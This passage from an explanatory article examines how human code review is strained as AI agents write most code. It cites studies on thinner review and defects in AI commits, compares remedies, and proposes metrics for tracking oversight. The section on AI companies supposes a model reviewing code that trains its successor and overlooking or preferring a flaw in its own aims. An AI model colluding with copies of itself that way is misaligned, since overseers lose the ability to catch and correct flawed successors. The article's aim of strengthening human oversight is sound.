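The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which suggests that the extra hours were worthwhile. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams were approving code with little scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the update. Woodruff still cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages.

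Hiring more reviewers may not help much, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews. Engineers have traditionally come to know code by writing it. If agents write nearly all of it, fewer people could know each part of a system while the amount of code to review grows.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review gets no faster, the firms' software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341%. The technology is changing too fast to put much trust in a five-year forecast, but the gap between the two results is a fair measure of how tempted managers will be to speed up review. They could make it faster, or only make it look faster, for example by having one model approve another's work. Woodruff points out that approval times fall either way, so a dashboard won't show the difference.

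### A company where review became thinner

Firms with 44% more code could find the extra hours, but one company had to deal with a much larger rise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized maker of business software whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly met the target in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-authored work.

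The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

| Pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

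The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, but their number rose about ninefold because the company also handles more pull requests. For every 100 it used to handle, it now handles 310, so the number without human review rose from 11 to 99.

Reviewers behaved much as if they had a fixed amount of time for reviews. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after adopting AI, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Someone who approves silently may still have read every line, so the comment figures overstate the loss of scrutiny to some degree. Scrutiny fell across the whole queue, not just for AI-authored pull requests, which received about 9% more human comments than others of the same size from the same author and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

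*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that among 669 developers in public projects, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. The same thing happened among 228 developers in projects with no visible agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development rather than to agents. But agents often leave no visible trace, so some of the supposedly agent-free projects may have been using them, which weakens the comparison.

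Chen and Stratton found stricter review and He and colleagues found thinner review, most likely because the volume of code differed. Reviewers can handle 50% more code with extra effort, but when the number of pull requests triples, some are merged unread. The evidence at the high end comes from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target that rewarded merging, so review could start to fail at a quite different volume elsewhere.

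### Bigger changes, longer queues

The size of each change matters as well as the total. DX reports that the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 within a year, and blames AI's wordiness. That is a rise of 64%, though DX describes it as nearly double. AI's share rose at the same time, but this doesn't prove that AI caused the growth. He and colleagues make a closer comparison at their own company, where the median AI-authored pull request had 66 lines and the median for other work was 41.

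The gap is wider among large changes. Larridin, a software vendor, cites LinearB's figures on more than 8.1 million pull requests. LinearB sells tools for managing engineering teams. At the 75th percentile, pull requests written with AI help had 408 lines, compared with 157 for those written without it. Pull requests from agents waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to start, compared with 201 minutes for unassisted ones.

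*Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes the same problem at Assembled, a company that makes customer-support software. After its engineers adopted agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16, and it became normal for one engineer to have dozens of pull requests waiting. The engineers felt much faster but merged only slightly more. CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for other companies, sees unfinished work accumulating across its customers. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in its newsletter Confident Commit, reports that the typical daily number of automatic runs on unmerged branches had grown by 40% since the start of the year, while most teams weren't delivering any faster.

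GitHub advises reviewers to send back an agent's pull request if it is too large and has no clear plan, and to ask for smaller pieces before writing any comments. This should help because small, self-contained changes are easier to understand, but it doesn't reduce the number of lines. Splitting changes can raise only the reading speed in the formula. A manager who counts pull requests will also see the team's output go up when nothing else has changed.

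### What gets past reviewers

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines AI code after people accept it. The study covers 302,579 commits that carried the mark of one of five AI tools, from 6,299 public repositories with at least 100 stars. The researchers ran static analysis tools, which look for faults without running the program, on the affected files before and after each commit. They counted a problem as introduced by AI if it appeared only after the commit and on a line the commit had changed.

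They found 484,366 problems, but only 9.1% of the commits introduced any.

| Type of problem | Introduced | Part of total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Catching every error and ignoring it |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | Using a variable that nobody defined |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | Building a file path from unchecked input |

A code smell makes a program harder to maintain without breaking it. AI commits also removed 439,817 smells, slightly more than they added. But they added more correctness problems than they removed, and about 1.5 security problems for each one they removed. In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, for example, the agent Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

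Of the problems the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. Among those more than nine months old, the share was 22.8%. If maintainers were steadily fixing old problems, a smaller share of the older ones should have remained, so problems that survive the first few months may stay for a long time.

Liu and colleagues analysed only AI commits, so their results can't show whether people would have done better. When two of the researchers inspected a sample, about 86% of the reported problems were real. The search covered commits on every branch, including some that the project may never have merged. Problems on those branches would count as gone, so the survival rate for merged code may be higher than 22.7%.

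Free tools found all these problems automatically, but many projects either didn't run such tools or ignored the results. A reviewer's time is better spent on faults that no tool can detect, such as a correct calculation of the wrong quantity, and the study has no data on those.

Measurements of code after merging look better than many people feared. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five agents on public projects, found that the expected build-up of poor code did not appear during its study period. The odds that a team would later undo a change were half the baseline for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. A project that knows which agent wrote a change could use these differences to decide how closely to read it, allowing for the different kinds of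 work people give each agent.

These results are reassuring, but reverts and bug reports reflect only the faults that people notice. If people read less of the code, they may also take longer to notice its faults, and the figures would then stay flat for a while even as quality fell.

Surveys about checking AI code need to be read more carefully than the logs. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study which concluded that verification "has not kept pace". Nearly all teams would be expected to ship AI code when AI writes more than half of merged code, and a team can check that code thoroughly before shipping it. Anyone who quotes such a survey should name its sponsor, because some sponsors, such as Sonar, sell verification tools.

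### Adding capacity

Teams can reduce how much of the code people need to read, or help people read it faster. They use four methods, each with a serious weakness.

**AI reviewers** are already common. Osmani cites GitHub's figures in *Agentic Code Review*: Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews, and an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the platform. About 79% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had adopted AI review tools by the November version, although people still did most of the reviewing.

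At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Those bugs had all got past the checks Anthropic had at the time, so the reviewer is an improvement, but one much too small to offset the growth in code. If engineers merge eight times as much code, and new code contains such bugs as often as old code did, catching a third leaves 8 × 2/3, or about 5.3, times as many incidents. The reviewer would have to catch seven in every eight to keep the number level. Anthropic hasn't said how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, which also affects how much time it saves.

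Most of the bugs in that test came from people, and Claude came to the code fresh. It may do worse on code that Claude wrote, because the author and the reviewer can make the same mistakes. Suppose that 100 faults consist of 70 slips, of which an AI review catches 70% each time, and 30 that follow from a wrong assumption about the system that both models make. One review leaves 51 faults, two leave 36 and three leave 32, and further reviews by the same model would never catch the 30. A reviewer from a different company should share fewer of the author's mistakes, though models trained on much the same text will still have some in common. Withholding the author's explanation from the reviewer might also help, since a convincing explanation can lead the reviewer into the same mistake.

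With **review by risk**, people read only the changes that could do real damage. Assembled built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk pull requests, and Wang calls the early results very promising. In the eightfold example, if 60% of the lines were low-risk, daily reading would fall from 2.7 hours to about 1.1.

A system has to pick out the low-risk changes, and nobody reads the dangerous ones it clears by mistake. If 5 in every 100 changes are dangerous and the system wrongly clears one in ten of those, one in every 200 changes is dangerous and goes through without a human reading it. With eight times as many changes, that happens eight times as often. A team can measure the risk by having people read a random sample of the changes the system approved. If they read 300 and find nothing dangerous, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved changes are dangerous.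 If they read only 50 and find nothing dangerous, they can be equally confident only that the share is below about 6%.

**Better tests** have the strongest record in ordinary use. CircleCI found that teams were running more checks on each change by August 2026, and that success rates on the main branch had recovered from a five-year low. Awan found that developers who adopted agents became slightly more disciplined about testing. But an agent often writes the tests as well as the code. If it misunderstands a request and applies a discount after tax instead of before, its test will expect the wrong price and pass. Tests are a stronger check when a person decides the expected results before the agent starts. They also add to the code that people have to read.

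A **machine-checked proof** shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas tests try only some inputs. A small, well-understood program confirms each step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it. Writing such proofs used to be too slow for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs that it found.

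Proofs mostly avoid the blind-spot problem, because the proof checker doesn't rely on the model's assumptions. But a proof covers only the stated property. For one library, the proofs establish that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't establish that the library does what its users want, and for most business software nobody has written that down precisely. People would still have to read each stated property and judge whether it is the right one. These statements are usually much shorter than the code, so proofs could save a lot of reading wherever the important properties are easy to state.

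### Inside AI companies

If nobody reads the code in a company's accounting software, the company finds out about a bug when a customer complains. An AI company's code also trains its next model, tests whether that model is safe to release, and monitors what the model does. A bug in a safety test might make a dangerous model look safe, and no customer complaint would reveal it.

Anthropic expects this problem to grow. It reasons that once AI code is as good as human code, engineers will stop writing code and only review it, and that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if they can't keep up with Claude. Many of its staff already consider Claude's code about as good as a person's. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

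An accounting firm slowed by a review bottleneck loses some sales, but an AI company racing others has a much stronger reason to remove the bottleneck, and the quickest way is to let the model approve more of the work. Claude would then write and review code that helps train its successor. If the model had a flaw in its aims as well as in its knowledge, a second copy reviewing the code might overlook the flaw or even prefer it. Anthropic raises the possibility that rare misbehaviour in present models could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors.

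The most hopeful reply is that little of the new code needs careful reading. Much of a 45-fold rise may be one-off analysis, internal tools and tests. If a tenth of those 4,500 illustrative lines a day affects training, safety testing or monitoring, reading it takes 1.5 hours, which people could manage. The disagreement is then about whether a company can reliably identify that tenth. Code that looks ordinary can matter a great deal, such as a script that filters training data or a default setting that turns off a log. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test whether a named person understands each important contribution. The audits could also show whether the company had correctly identified which code is important.

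### Figures that would show oversight slipping

Any company with logs of its pull requests could publish the following figures each quarter, beside its AI code share.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Human review time per line | Minutes of active review ÷ merged lines, without generated files | Falls without better tests or tools to explain it |
| Merges that nobody read | Merged pull requests with no human review ÷ all merged | Rises, especially in sensitive code |
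| Silent approvals | Pull requests that people approved without comment ÷ all with human review | Rises as the load per reviewer rises |
| Implied reading speed | Lines in a pull request ÷ time its reviewer had it open | Faster than anybody can read |
| Reviewers who know the code | Reviews by someone who has worked on that part ÷ all reviews | Falls as agents write more of it |
| Missed faults | Serious faults that a second reader finds in a random sample of approved changes | Rises |

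Review time should be measured as the time people spend actively reviewing, not the time a pull request spends waiting. Waiting time rises when reviewers are overloaded, but a fall can mean either that they have caught up or that they have stopped reading the code. Implied reading speed is useful for judging individual reviews. Someone who approves a 1,200-line change after four minutes would have had to read 18,000 lines an hour, so they probably didn't read it.

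Most of these figures are easy to manipulate once a company sets targets for them. Reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else, or ask a model to write their comments. The rate of missed faults is the hardest to fake, if someone outside the team picks the sample and the second reader doesn't know who approved the change. It also takes the most time to measure. Reading 300 changes of 72 lines each at 300 lines an hour would take about 72 hours, which is less than half an hour per engineer each quarter at a company with a few hundred engineers.
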